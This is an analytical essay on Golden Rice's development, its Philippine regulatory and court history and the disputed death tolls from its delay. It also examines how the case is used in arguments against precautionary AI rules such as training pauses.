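# Golden Rice and the human cost of precautionary AI regulation

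## What is Golden Rice, and what has happened to it since 2000?

Golden Rice is rice genetically modified to make beta-carotene, an orange plant pigment, in the grain. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, which many children in poor rice-eating countries lack. The inventors published their work in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the crop for planting, but a Philippine court stopped the planting in 2024. Supporters blame the delay for a great many deaths, and opponents of pauses and precautionary rules for artificial intelligence cite the story as a warning about the harm caution can do. The strength of that example depends on what the rice could do and what exactly stopped it.

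### Vitamin A and white rice

Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind and are more likely to die of common infections such as measles. People must get vitamin A from food, either directly from liver, eggs and milk or by converting the beta-carotene in leafy and orange vegetables. White rice has no vitamin A. The rice plant makes beta-carotene in its leaves, but there is practically none in the endosperm, the starchy part of the grain that remains after milling.

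Vitamin A deficiency appears in households where people eat little besides rice. A child who also eats greens or eggs may get enough of the vitamin, but Keith West, a nutrition researcher at Johns Hopkins University, has pointed out that foods rich in vitamin A are often out of season or too expensive for these families.

Since the 1990s, government health programmes have given vitamin A supplements to children between six months and five years old, typically twice a year. By 2017, more than 80 countries ran such programmes. Golden Rice's developers meant it to work alongside the supplements, as a source of vitamin A that farmers could grow and replant from their own seed.

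### How the grain makes beta-carotene

Ingo Potrykus of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich and Peter Beyer of the University of Freiburg led the team that made the first version of Golden Rice, after eight years of work. Rice endosperm contains geranylgeranyl diphosphate, a molecule that can be converted into beta-carotene, but it lacks the chain of enzymes needed to convert it.

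The team took a gene called *psy* from the daffodil. It codes for phytoene synthase, an enzyme that joins two molecules of the raw material into phytoene, which is colourless. Plants need several enzymes to turn phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment of tomatoes, but the soil bacterium *Erwinia uredovora* does it with one, so the team used the bacterium's gene, *crtI*. The enzyme lycopene cyclase then closes the two ends of the lycopene molecule into rings, which makes it beta-carotene. The researchers expected to have to add a gene for the cyclase too, but rice endosperm already has a working one, so grain with only the two added genes is yellow instead of red.

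The prototype contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene) per gram of rice grown in a greenhouse. A child would have had to eat a great deal of it to benefit. In 2005 researchers at the agrochemical company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with its counterpart from maize, which works much better in rice. Their best plants contained 37 micrograms of carotenoids per gram, 23 times as much as the prototype, and up to 31 micrograms of that was beta-carotene.

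That was the laboratory's best plant, and it is a poor guide to what a family would have eaten. Government lawyers made a more modest claim to the Philippine Court of Appeals, saying that the rice Philippine regulators approved could supply up to 30 to 50 percent of the daily vitamin A requirement, according to Associate Justice Jennifer Joy Ong's 2024 ruling. Beta-carotene also breaks down after harvest, and researchers still disagree about how much survives storage and cooking. Philippine opponents made this one of their objections in 2019, citing an Indian study and arguing that farmers would have to vacuum-pack the unmilled rice.

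Guangwen Tang and colleagues at Tufts University fed Golden Rice to healthy adults and reported in 2009 that they converted its beta-carotene into vitamin A effectively. In 2012 Tang's group reported that the rice worked as well as beta-carotene dissolved in oil for Chinese children aged six to eight. The journal retracted that paper in 2015 because the consent forms were inadequate and the researchers lacked approval from an ethics board in China. Reviewers found no sign that the rice had harmed the children. The evidence that people can get vitamin A from the rice is fairly good, although the evidence for children comes from the retracted paper. Nobody has tested the rice on severely undernourished children, the group it is for, so any figure for the lives it would save is an estimate.

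### The precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol

Golden Rice appeared just as governments were deciding how international law should treat genetically modified organisms. They relied on the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

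Principle 15 is a weak version of the idea. It removes one excuse for inaction but does not require anyone to prove that a new product is safe, and the words "cost-effective" leave room to consider what a protective measure costs. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new, who must show that it is safe before it is allowed. The difference is large in practice because no experiment can rule out every harm. Under a strong version, uncertainty can be enough to stop a product, and the harm of going without it has no obvious place in the decision.

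Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000, the same month *Science* published Potrykus and Beyer's paper. The Protocol is a binding treaty on the movement of living modified organisms, such as viable seed, between countries. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the importing country must be notified and give its consent, and it must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment. If the science is uncertain, the country may refuse or restrict the import but is not required to. On this point the Protocol is closer to the weak version of the precautionary principle than to the strong one, though countries may adopt stricter rules at home.

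The Philippines wrote both texts into its own rules. A 2006 executive order directed agencies to let the precautionary approach guide decisions on modified organisms and to involve the public. A joint circular that five government departments issued in 2016 made risk assessment mandatory and barred officials from treating a lack of scientific knowledge as evidence of any particular level of risk, or of the absence of risk.

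### From the laboratory to the first harvests

The inventors had used techniques covered by company patents. In 2000 they gave the commercial rights to the agrochemical company Zeneca, which soon became part of Syngenta, in return for freedom to give the rice to poor farmers. Other patent holders, including Monsanto, granted free licences. A farmer who earns less than $10,000 a year from the rice owes no royalties and may keep seed for the next season.

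Breeding went more slowly. Louisiana State University ran the first field trials in 2004. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a non-profit centre in the Philippines, then worked with the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. On 8 August 2013 protesters destroyed one of their trial plots in the Bicol region. Solidagro's *International Day of Action against Golden Rice* (2024), an account from the opponents' side, reports that more than 400 farmers and activists uprooted the plants, and that campaigners have marked the date every year since.

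At about the same time, IRRI stopped breeding from a line called GR2R, which had yielded less than local varieties in trials. It switched to GR2E, which has the same added genes at a different place in the genome, so breeders had to start the crossing again.

In December 2015, the Philippine Supreme Court ruled against field trials of Bt eggplant, which is genetically modified to resist insects. The court also struck down the existing rules on modified crops and froze new applications until the government wrote better rules. Government departments issued the new rules in a joint circular in 2016. In July of that year, the court set its decision aside because the eggplant trials had long since ended.

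On 28 February 2017, PhilRice filed under the new circular, 17 years after the paper in *Science*. It asked the Bureau of Plant Industry, the regulator, for permission to run field trials. Together with IRRI, it also asked for clearance of GR2E as food and animal feed. In April, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, protested and demanded a hearing.

PhilRice lists food-safety approvals in Australia and New Zealand in February 2018, in Canada in March and in the United States in May, all before the Philippines approved the rice. These approvals covered eating the rice but not growing it in Asia. The Philippine bureau issued a field-trial permit on 20 May 2019 and a permit for food and feed on 10 December 2019. PhilRice completed the trials in 2020. On 21 July 2021 it received the biosafety permit for commercial planting, four years and five months after it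 applied for the trials.

The bureau approved the seed for registration in April 2022, and the first harvests followed. Farmers reportedly brought in more than 100 tons, a tiny amount for a staple food. That figure comes from a headline carried with *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops.

### The ruling of April 2024

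The opponents first appealed to the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary turned them down in June 2022. On 17 October 2022 they petitioned the Supreme Court directly for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment where the threatened damage would reach people in two or more cities or provinces. Eight individuals and six organisations signed the petition, including MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia, the peasant movement KMP and an alliance concerned with children. They sued PhilRice, three cabinet secretaries, the head of the Bureau of Plant Industry, and the University of the Philippines Los Baños, which developed Bt eggplant, a crop the case also covered.

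The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023, requiring the agencies to respond, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear evidence. That court ruled for the petitioners on 17 April 2024, while they were still asking for a temporary order against planting.

In her decision, Ong treated precaution as a rule of evidence. Philippine procedure requires judges in environmental cases to apply the principle when full scientific certainty about cause and effect is lacking, and to give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. She read this as moving the burden of evidence onto "those desiring to change the status quo", here the agencies and the developers. She quoted Principle 15 and the Cartagena Protocol in support, but neither text contains this reversed burden, which is characteristic of the strong version of the principle. She treated precaution as a last resort,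 however, and wrote that the case for it is strongest when uncertainty, possible irreversible harm and possible serious harm occur together. The court found all three for both the rice and the eggplant.

The testimony behind that finding is uneven. Ong accepted that a comprehensive literature shows genetically modified foods to be safe, but said that independent studies and "anecdotes" kept the court from ruling out serious risks. Much of what she quotes is about other crops. A community doctor described skin complaints near fields of insect-resistant corn but admitted not having been able to do a complete study. A farmer had raised concerns about how Golden Rice would affect her community's health, but when one of the judges asked her about this, she said the direct impact would not be great and that farm chemicals worried her more.

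The petitioners had a better case on contamination. Pollen or stray seed can carry added genes into other rice, and one of their experts listed incidents in China in 2005 and the United States in 2006 in which unapproved modified rice was found in the ordinary supply. Contamination threatens the livelihoods of certified organic farmers, who are not allowed to grow modified crops, but these incidents are much weaker evidence that anyone would fall ill. The environment department had concluded that cross-pollination was unlikely to pose a significant risk, since rice mostly pollinates itself, and that the crop carried no toxin or insecticidal or herbicidal trait.

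Precaution was only part of the decision. The judges also found that no agency was actively monitoring the crops after approval. Officials had judged Golden Rice equivalent to ordinary rice and saw no reason to check on the people eating it. Instead, they read the scientific literature and waited for citizens to file complaints through a website that many farmers cannot access.

The court also found fault with the biosafety committee in Isabela, one of the two trial provinces. The 2016 circular required a local committee that included an elected official. PhilRice's committee had no one serving in that capacity when it endorsed the application in 2017, or when the bureau issued the trial permit in May 2019. PhilRice asked to add one eight days later. One original member was an elected village councillor at the time of the application, but the court did not count her because she sat on the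 committee as president of a federation of rural clubs. It held the trial permit invalid, and because a planting permit requires a valid field trial, the planting permit was invalid too. A court could have reached that result without taking any view on precaution. But Ong refused to accept near-compliance because the possible risks left no room for leniency, so this part of the ruling was not entirely separate from precaution.

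The court revoked the planting permit and ordered PhilRice to stop commercial propagation. It barred planting until the agencies submit "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements", but did not define what would count as proof. It also told the agencies to present concrete plans for monitoring and stronger risk assessment. The eighth item of its orders froze all applications to test, grow, import or eat any genetically modified organism until those plans were in place.

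The court deleted that item four months later, on 15 August 2024, and left everything else in place. The petitioners themselves had asked the court to change it because the Philippines imports modified corn and soya for animal feed, and the government's lawyers shared the concern. The Inquirer's *CA* reported that the court deleted the item because other applicants had never had a chance to be heard.

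### The appeal and the crops that came after

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court and asked it to suspend the ruling in the meantime, announcing the petition on 5 November 2024 (PhilRice, 2024). The latest firm news of the appeal is from December 2025. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo—USDA* (2025), citing a United States Department of Agriculture report, reported that the court was still reviewing the case, the ban was in force, and government projects to support the crop had also been halted.

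Farmers in a pilot in Ilocos Norte, the Philippines, grew NSIC Rc 648, a high-zinc rice variety. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (July 2026) has a correct headline, but the attached summary wrongly calls the harvest Malusog Rice, the Philippine brand name of Golden Rice, which is registered as Rc 682GR2E. The harvest is therefore no evidence that anyone is growing Golden Rice again.

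Other modified crops have fared better. According to the Manila Bulletin, Philippine farmers had 741,000 hectares of modified corn in February 2025, although Bohol, Negros Occidental and some other places ban such crops. In April 2026 the Bureau of Plant Industry approved a second nutritional rice for planting. ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026) identifies it as PhilRice's HIZ039, which carries genes from rice and from an Asian wild apple. Its developers intend it to supply 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc that preschool children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. If the April 2024 freeze had stayed in place, the bureau could not have considered HIZ039 until the court's conditions were met.

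ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that HIZ039 still has to go through variety registration and nutritional evaluation. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG, a familiar opponent, called for an immediate suspension in June. MASIPAG argued that monitoring remains inadequate and that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which new seeds will not fix.

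## What caused the delay, and how many lives did it cost?

Twenty-one years passed between the paper in *Science* and the first planting permit. In *Lessons from the 'Humanitarian Golden Rice' project*, Potrykus (2010) argued that the rice was at least ten years behind a comparable conventional variety and that the rules on genetic engineering were "exclusively" to blame. He also argued that the delay had caused millions of deaths. In *Regulation must be revolutionized* (2010), he suggested that, under better rules, other crops of this kind that were ready in the lab might reach people in 5 years instead of 15.

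In 2019, the science writer Ed Regis similarly concluded that government rules hindered Golden Rice more than any of its detractors did, according to ISAAA's *'Oppressively burdensome' Gov't Regulations Impede Longed-for Approval of Golden Rice*. He traces those rules to irrational fear and to the precautionary principle in the Cartagena Protocol. But the Protocol does not require any country to refuse a crop, so much of the strictness he objects to must have come from national governments.

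In *Disembedding grain* (2016), anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and rice researcher Dominic Glover attribute the delay to problems with the rice itself. They argue that the developers treated Golden Rice as a generic vitamin tablet that could go into any rice anywhere. In practice, breeders struggled to produce varieties that grew well in the Philippines, and early lines did poorly in test plots. Stone's university, WashU, reported the conclusion in *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* as a finding that activists were not to blame. Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played ‘no role’ in delaying Golden Rice?* (2016) disputed that, pointing to the huge resources opponents had put into stopping the rice. The scale of that effort doesn't establish how many years the opposition added.

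A better answer to Stone and Glover comes from Adrian Dubock, who manages the humanitarian project behind the rice and had set out his case in 2014. The agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) draw on it in *Golden Rice*. Regulators approve a modified crop one "event" at a time, meaning a single insertion of the new genes at one place in the genome. Each event needs its own expensive set of safety studies. Developers therefore choose one event early and cross it into every local variety, although testing several in parallel would give them a better chance of success. On this view, the rules contributed to the breeding failures too. GR2R yielded poorly for biological reasons, but the cost of regulation helps explain why breeders had no other line equally far along when it failed.

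### What the dates show

The dates do not fit any of these accounts completely.

| Period | What held the rice up in the Philippines |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | The prototype contained little beta-carotene |
| 2005–2013 | Breeders crossed the trait into local varieties and ran confined trials; GR2R yielded poorly |
| 2013–February 2017 | Breeders started again with GR2E; the eggplant case and the new rules overlapped with the last 14 months |
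| February 2017–July 2021 | Regulators reviewed the applications, and PhilRice ran the required field trials |
| July 2021–April 2024 | PhilRice multiplied seed, and farmers brought in small harvests |
| Since April 2024 | The court's ban |

When Potrykus wrote in 2010, the improved rice was five years old and PhilRice was seven years from filing its application. He told Slate (2013) that his team estimated even the prototype held enough beta-carotene for children, though they had no trial data to prove it. A reply to him in GMWatch's *Thousands Blind for Want of GM Rice?*, from a group that opposes modified crops, pointed out that crossing a trait into good varieties takes several years, and field-testing them several more, whatever the rules are. Seeds had reached IRRI in 2001, according to Food Revolution Network, and by 2008 it was running confined trials of two versions of the rice in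 four varieties. If we count Potrykus's own five years from 2005, the rice would have been ready in 2010. It got its permit in 2021, a delay of about eleven years, and regulators had an application for less than half of that time.

The rest of the delay is harder to attribute. Breeding would have taken years under any rules, and the event-by-event system probably slowed it, but nobody has measured by how much. The claim that regulation "exclusively" caused the delay is too strong, and so is the claim that breeding problems rule out regulation as a cause. Bangladesh is a clearer case of regulatory delay. An application there has been waiting for a decision since 2017, according to *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026).

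Stone still maintained in 2024, in remarks quoted by GMWatch, that the rice was not ready because PhilRice had not finished breeding it to the standard of certified seed. The harvests of the previous two years are hard to reconcile with that claim, since a crop can be fit to grow before it meets that standard.

Activists seem to have directly caused little of the delay before 2021. Protesters destroyed one trial plot in 2013, at about the time IRRI was giving up on GR2R anyway. The lawsuit over Bt eggplant froze new applications for some months, while breeders were still working on GR2E. The opponents' one decisive act, the 2022 petition, came after the rice had received its permit.

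Activists' indirect role in the delay may have been much larger than their direct one. According to HumanProgress' *GM Crops Like Golden Rice Will Save Countless Children*, Greenpeace lobbied for very strict rules around the time of the January 2000 treaty meeting in Montreal. Wesseler and Zilberman say that India is not even considering the rice because of heavy domestic opposition. If lobbying produced the rules, blaming the rules is much the same as blaming the activists. But governments also had to consider trade interests and a wary public, and it is not known what they would have done without Greenpeace's lobbying.

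### How to build a death estimate

Every estimate of the lives lost is the product of roughly the same four numbers: annual deaths from vitamin A deficiency, the share of those people who would have eaten the rice, the share of their deaths it would have prevented, and the years of delay blamed on regulation.

The numbers in this example are invented. If 20,000 children die each year, 40 percent of them would have eaten the rice, the rice would have saved a quarter of those, and regulation delayed it by ten years, the total is 20,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 10, or 20,000 deaths. With a delay of four and a half years, the total falls to 9,000. If yearly deaths were also 5,000 rather than 20,000, it falls to 2,250.

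Published figures for the first factor differ by far more than that. Dubock (2017), in *An overview of agriculture, nutrition and fortification, supplementation and biofortification*, gives about 4,500 preventable child deaths a day. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Global, regional, and national burden of vitamin A deficiency (1990–2021)*, give 17,374 deaths for all of 2021, or about 48 a day. Some writers also leave factors out. In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg set twelve years of delay beside eight million child deaths. That was his count of every death from the deficiency worldwide, including children the rice would not have reached or saved.

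### Wesseler and Zilberman's 1.4 million life-years

The best-known academic estimate comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. They estimate that Golden Rice would have brought India benefits far greater than its costs. Because India still had not introduced it, they conclude that the government must have perceived some further cost, and they calculate how large that cost would have to be for waiting to make sense.

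In their model, a government can introduce the rice now or wait. If it acts now, it gains the net benefit *N* (better health, minus spending on publicity and breeding) but takes on the perceived cost *G*, which it can never undo. If it waits, news about that cost will arrive at some unknown date. With probability *q* the fear turns out to be groundless and the government introduces the rice; otherwise it never does. Acting now is worth *N* − *G*. Waiting is worth *qNh*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the discount rate and *h* is the yearly rate at which news arrives, so that the expected wait is 1/*h* years. Waiting is therefore the better choice when

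*G* > *N* × (*r* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*r* + *h*).

They put *N* at $2.76 billion, *q* at one half, *r* at about 3 percent and the expected wait at ten years. The fraction comes to 0.61, so India's government must have perceived costs of at least $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over a decade. That is about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. The formula also implies that a feared cost weighs more heavily the sooner new information is expected. Opponents therefore gain most by raising new objections shortly before a decision.

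The estimate of 1.4 million life-years does not depend on any of this. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated it from an earlier study of India by Alexander Stein and colleagues. They used the study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice saves about 204,000 life-years a year, or about 9 percent of the 2.3 million India was losing annually to the deficiency. Over the ten years from 2002 to 2012, the savings come to 2.04 million life-years, or 1,424,680 after discounting at 3 percent. A young child's death counts for about 28 life-years on the scale Olvera uses, and the total also includes blindness and illness.

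The estimate is cautious in some respects. It leaves out stunted growth, and under the optimistic scenario the perceived costs would have to be $11.6 billion. But it starts in 2002, when the only Golden Rice was the prototype. The calculation also applies the rice's long-run average benefit from the first year, although new seed spreads slowly, and it holds India's burden of deficiency constant for a decade. The inference about perceived costs also depends on the 2002 start. In 2015, in a piece carried by GMWatch, Stone noted that Indian breeders were still working on the rice and that no release was in prospect there. Because the crop was unfinished, the Indian government's failure to approve it reveals very little about its fears.

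In 2016, Wesseler and Zilberman replied to their critics that they had chosen 2002 because experienced breeders and genetic engineers expected the rice to be available by then, and that regulation had slowed it down afterwards. This defends the date as a forecast, but it blames regulation for every later setback, including those any new crop might have faced. Their argument about alternatives was stronger. They agreed that the rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives were available everywhere, but said they had studied India because vitamin A deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

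### Olvera's 106,000 deaths

Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published the most detailed recent estimate in 2026, along with her code. She calculates that the delay killed about 106,000 children in 11 countries between 2006 and 2024, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000, and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000. India accounts for 79,000 of the deaths.

For each country and year, she estimates how many deaths of children under five are due to vitamin A deficiency, assuming that a deficient child is 1.75 times as likely to die as other children. She subtracts children whom supplements already protect. She then multiplies by the share of the crop that would have been Golden Rice, which rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 70 percent, and by a measure of how much good the rice would do. She reduces the result by a quarter because trials disagree about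 how far vitamin A cuts child mortality. Pooled results show reductions of 12 to 24 percent, while the largest trial, in northern India, found only about 4 percent.

Her assumptions about the grain are more modest than many supporters'. She uses 6.3 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, the midpoint of field measurements in the Philippines and Bangladesh, and finds that an Indian child would get only 19 percent of the daily requirement from the rice. But she assumes that the first small amounts of vitamin A do the most good, so that 19 percent of the requirement prevents 37 percent of the relevant deaths. She estimated the exponent used in that step herself. She also assumes that 65 percent of the beta-carotene survives three to six months of storage, although about 13 percent was left after ten weeks in the study she cites.

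Because she published the formula, anyone can change one input at a time and see what happens:

| Change to Olvera's calculation | Child deaths, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 106,000 |
| Benefit in proportion to the dose | about 54,000 |
| The World Health Organization's general conversion rate for beta-carotene | about 53,000 |
| 13 percent survives storage | about 40,000 |
| India left out | about 27,000 |

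Olvera takes her child death figures from the United Nations, and they change from year to year, so an early objection that she relies on mortality figures from the 1990s is only partly right. But her risk ratio of 1.75 comes from studies published between 1983 and 1993, when measles and diarrhoea killed far more children. She also uses an old figure for how common the deficiency is in India, starting from 57 percent of children in 2000 and lowering it by 2 percent a year, which leaves about 40 percent in 2017. A national survey of 2016–2018, which she mentions in a note, used newer methods and found 17.5 percent. Using that figure would halve her estimate of Indian deaths for those years.

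Critics also say she ignores the low yields of the early lines. Her launch dates run from 2006, in the Philippines, to 2013. She based her adoption curve on IR8, a rice that farmers took up in the 1960s and 1970s because it yielded so much more, but Golden Rice offers farmers no such gain. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, add that many families at risk do not grow rice, or are unlikely to plant the varieties that carry the trait. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* describes their surveys and interviews with more than 115 farmers in one Philippine rice-growing region, which left Stone doubtful that the grain would reach poor children.

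The blindness figure is less well supported than the death figure. Olvera calculates it by multiplying deaths by two to four, citing a World Health Organization ratio. That ratio seems to come from the organisation's old estimate that 250,000 to 500,000 vitamin A-deficient children go blind each year and half of them die within twelve months, so it describes only children who have already gone blind. Many other deficient children die of measles or diarrhoea without going blind first, and there is no obvious justification for multiplying their deaths by two or more.

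Olvera attributes the whole toll to a Greenpeace-led campaign, and Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* repeats the charge. The dates do not support that much certainty. The court's ban also explains little of the total, because it came only in the last year she counts. Her model gives about 130 preventable deaths a year in the Philippines, even if all the rice grown there were Golden Rice. She has invited corrections, but her headline figure is still 106,000 deaths.

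### What supplements and fortified food changed

Olvera's estimate fares worst against the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to estimate causes of death. Its data show deaths from vitamin A deficiency falling from 188,458 in 1990 to the 17,374 that Qin and colleagues report for 2021. *Trend and Burden of Vitamin A Deficiency in 1990–2021* (Lin, Qi and Sun, 2025) breaks the same data down by region and shows deaths in South Asia falling from 64,647 to 1,822. Olvera's inputs imply about 84,000 deaths in India alone in 2021, even after she subtracts the children whom supplements protect.

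By a rough recalculation, Golden Rice would have prevented about 2,400 deaths in all of South Asia by 2024. This assumes that South Asian deaths fell at a steady rate between 1990 and 2021, and it keeps Olvera's assumptions for India about the launch date, the spread of the seed and the benefit of the rice.

That estimate is probably too low, because the Global Burden study attributes only deaths from diarrhoea and measles to the deficiency, while the vitamin A trials measured deaths from every cause. It is also very uncertain, with an interval for 2021 that runs from below zero to about 76,000. The delay could plausibly have caused anywhere from a few thousand to several tens of thousands of deaths, but not the millions that Potrykus claimed.

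Lin and colleagues credit supplements with much of the fall in deaths, but their study tracks trends and cannot separate the effect of supplements from that of measles vaccination, cleaner water and rising incomes. Supplements also have limits that Golden Rice might have helped with. They reach about three-quarters of the children they are meant for worldwide, and about 60 percent in India. In a child with a poor diet, a dose improves vitamin A levels for three months at most, but doses are usually given six months apart. In sub-Saharan Africa, disability from vitamin A deficiency has hardly fallen since 1990.

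Food-based programmes have had trouble reaching people too. Health agencies have promoted orange-fleshed sweet potatoes across sub-Saharan Africa, but limited coverage and poor knowledge of nutrition have held the crop back. Lomborg put the cost of saving a life in India at $4,300 with supplements, $2,700 with fortified food and $100 with Golden Rice. The Golden Rice figure assumes that farmers adopt it and that poor children eat it.

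Supplements and better health care therefore left fewer deaths for the rice to prevent, especially in the later years. Golden Rice could have saved the most children in the early 2000s, when breeders had no variety ready to plant. By 2017, when PhilRice first applied, the number dying in Asia had probably already fallen a lot. About three-quarters of the remaining deaths in 2021 were in eastern and western sub-Saharan Africa. Olvera includes two countries from those regions, Nigeria and Tanzania, and rice is not the main staple in either.

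## How is Golden Rice used to argue against precaution in AI?

Critics of precautionary AI rules rarely mention Golden Rice by name. Many of them reason in the same way, though, with some other delayed technology as the example. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a useful technology arrives late, people die whom it would have saved.
2. Regulators take the blame for harm done by products they allow, but hardly any for keeping a good product back, so they err towards delay.
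3. AI promises very large benefits, especially in medicine.
4. Precautionary rules would hold AI back until its developers could show that it was safe.
5. Such rules will therefore cost lives, and nobody will count them, because nobody can say who the victims were.

Golden Rice is good evidence for step 1, which requires only that there were some deaths. The deaths of even a few thousand children, the low end of the plausible range, would be a serious loss.

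Step 2 draws more on the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the agency is too cautious because people blame it for a drug's unexpected effects, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting. In an interview in *No to the AI Pause* (2023), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly says that officials fear headlines about accidents with self-driving cars, and will remain hesitant until they also fear headlines about the harm caused by delay.

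Golden Rice is an awkward example of regulators blocking a technology because the victims of delay go unnoticed. Philippine regulators approved the rice, but a court later revoked the permit. The incentives were lopsided because opponents could sue officials for approving the rice, whereas a family whose child went blind in 2015 would have struggled to prove that the rice would have saved the child's sight. But the victims of this delay had received plenty of publicity, and the permit was still revoked. According to Reason, 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter in 2016 suggesting that Greenpeace's campaign was a "crime against humanity".

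### Who makes the argument

*The Coward's Epistemology* (Chip J, 2026), an essay for Capitalism Magazine, makes the most direct but least careful use of Golden Rice against precaution in AI. It begins with children going blind for lack of Golden Rice and ends with a list of technologies that precaution is supposedly holding back now, starting with AI for drug discovery. The essay criticises slow drug approval and the certification of self-driving cars, but it doesn't criticise any pause, licence or other rule aimed at AI models. Slow drug approval is a problem for any new compound, not only those found by AI.

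The essay gets several facts about the rice wrong. It cites a 2019 analysis in *Nature Biotechnology* for the claim that the delay cost India 1.4 million life-years "annually". The number comes from Wesseler and Zilberman's 2014 article in *Environment and Development Economics*, where it is the total for a decade. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* reported it correctly. A yearly loss of 1.4 million would be about seven times what the study assumed. The mistake may come from the study's wording. In a passage quoted in *Anti-Biotech Opposition to Golden Rice Has Cost 1.4 Million Life Years* (2014), a yearly cost of $199 million appears right beside the ten-year total.

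Chip J also dates the version with the maize gene to the mid-1990s, about ten years too early, which makes a finished crop seem to have gone unused for an extra decade. He says the Philippines came close to approving the rice but doesn't mention that it did approve it in 2021. The argument could still hold if these errors were corrected, but they all make the delay look worse than it was.

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, has made both halves of the argument in separate pieces. His 2019 essay, republished by Human Progress as *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle*, relies on Regis for its account of Golden Rice. The essay puts deaths from vitamin A deficiency at about a million a year, more than five times the Global Burden of Disease figure even for 1990.

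Thierer's other example in that essay has better numbers. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the nuclear share of Japan's electricity fell from 30 percent to zero within 14 months. The country burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that 1,280 people died of the cold over four years as a result, compared with a projected 130 deaths from radiation. Because the reactors already existed, this estimate doesn't require guessing when they would have been ready or whether people would have used them, as estimates for Golden Rice do.

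Soon after that essay, Thierer added that it would be imprudent to ban all new AI for fear of a Terminator scenario, but he did not base this on Golden Rice. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) contains his full argument about AI, with the Wright brothers, nuclear power and aviation as examples. He argues that engineers learn by trial and error, so requiring proof of safety in advance also stops them from learning how to make a product safer. He makes exceptions for harms that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he thinks precaution is the right default for autonomous weapons.

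Ronald Bailey, who writes for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, has defended Golden Rice since 2000, but he does not mention it in his articles on AI. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, from 2023, he relies on failed predictions of doom, such as Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate of three-to-one odds against human survival. He comes closer to the argument that delay does harm in *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, where he says AI could reduce existing harms by speeding up new medicines and diagnostics.

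In that article, Bailey criticizes a Hawaii bill that would require "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers. He takes the precautionary principle to mean proving that a product will never harm anyone. The bill is strict, but it calls for regulation where an activity creates "a substantial possible risk", which is a narrower test than the one Bailey describes.

Others make only the general point that delay can do harm. In *No to the AI Pause*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis asks how the pandemic would have gone if somebody had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the old and gravely ill have little time to wait for cures that advanced AI might bring.

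### Which AI rules resemble crop approval?

Anyone making this argument also has to specify which rule would do the damage. A pause on training would stop developers from making more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Decoder, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. In October 2025, the institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was not a call for a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

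In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a plan in which the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then build up slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. An opponent can apply Olvera's argument about Golden Rice to this plan by counting the years of delay and asking who will die during them.

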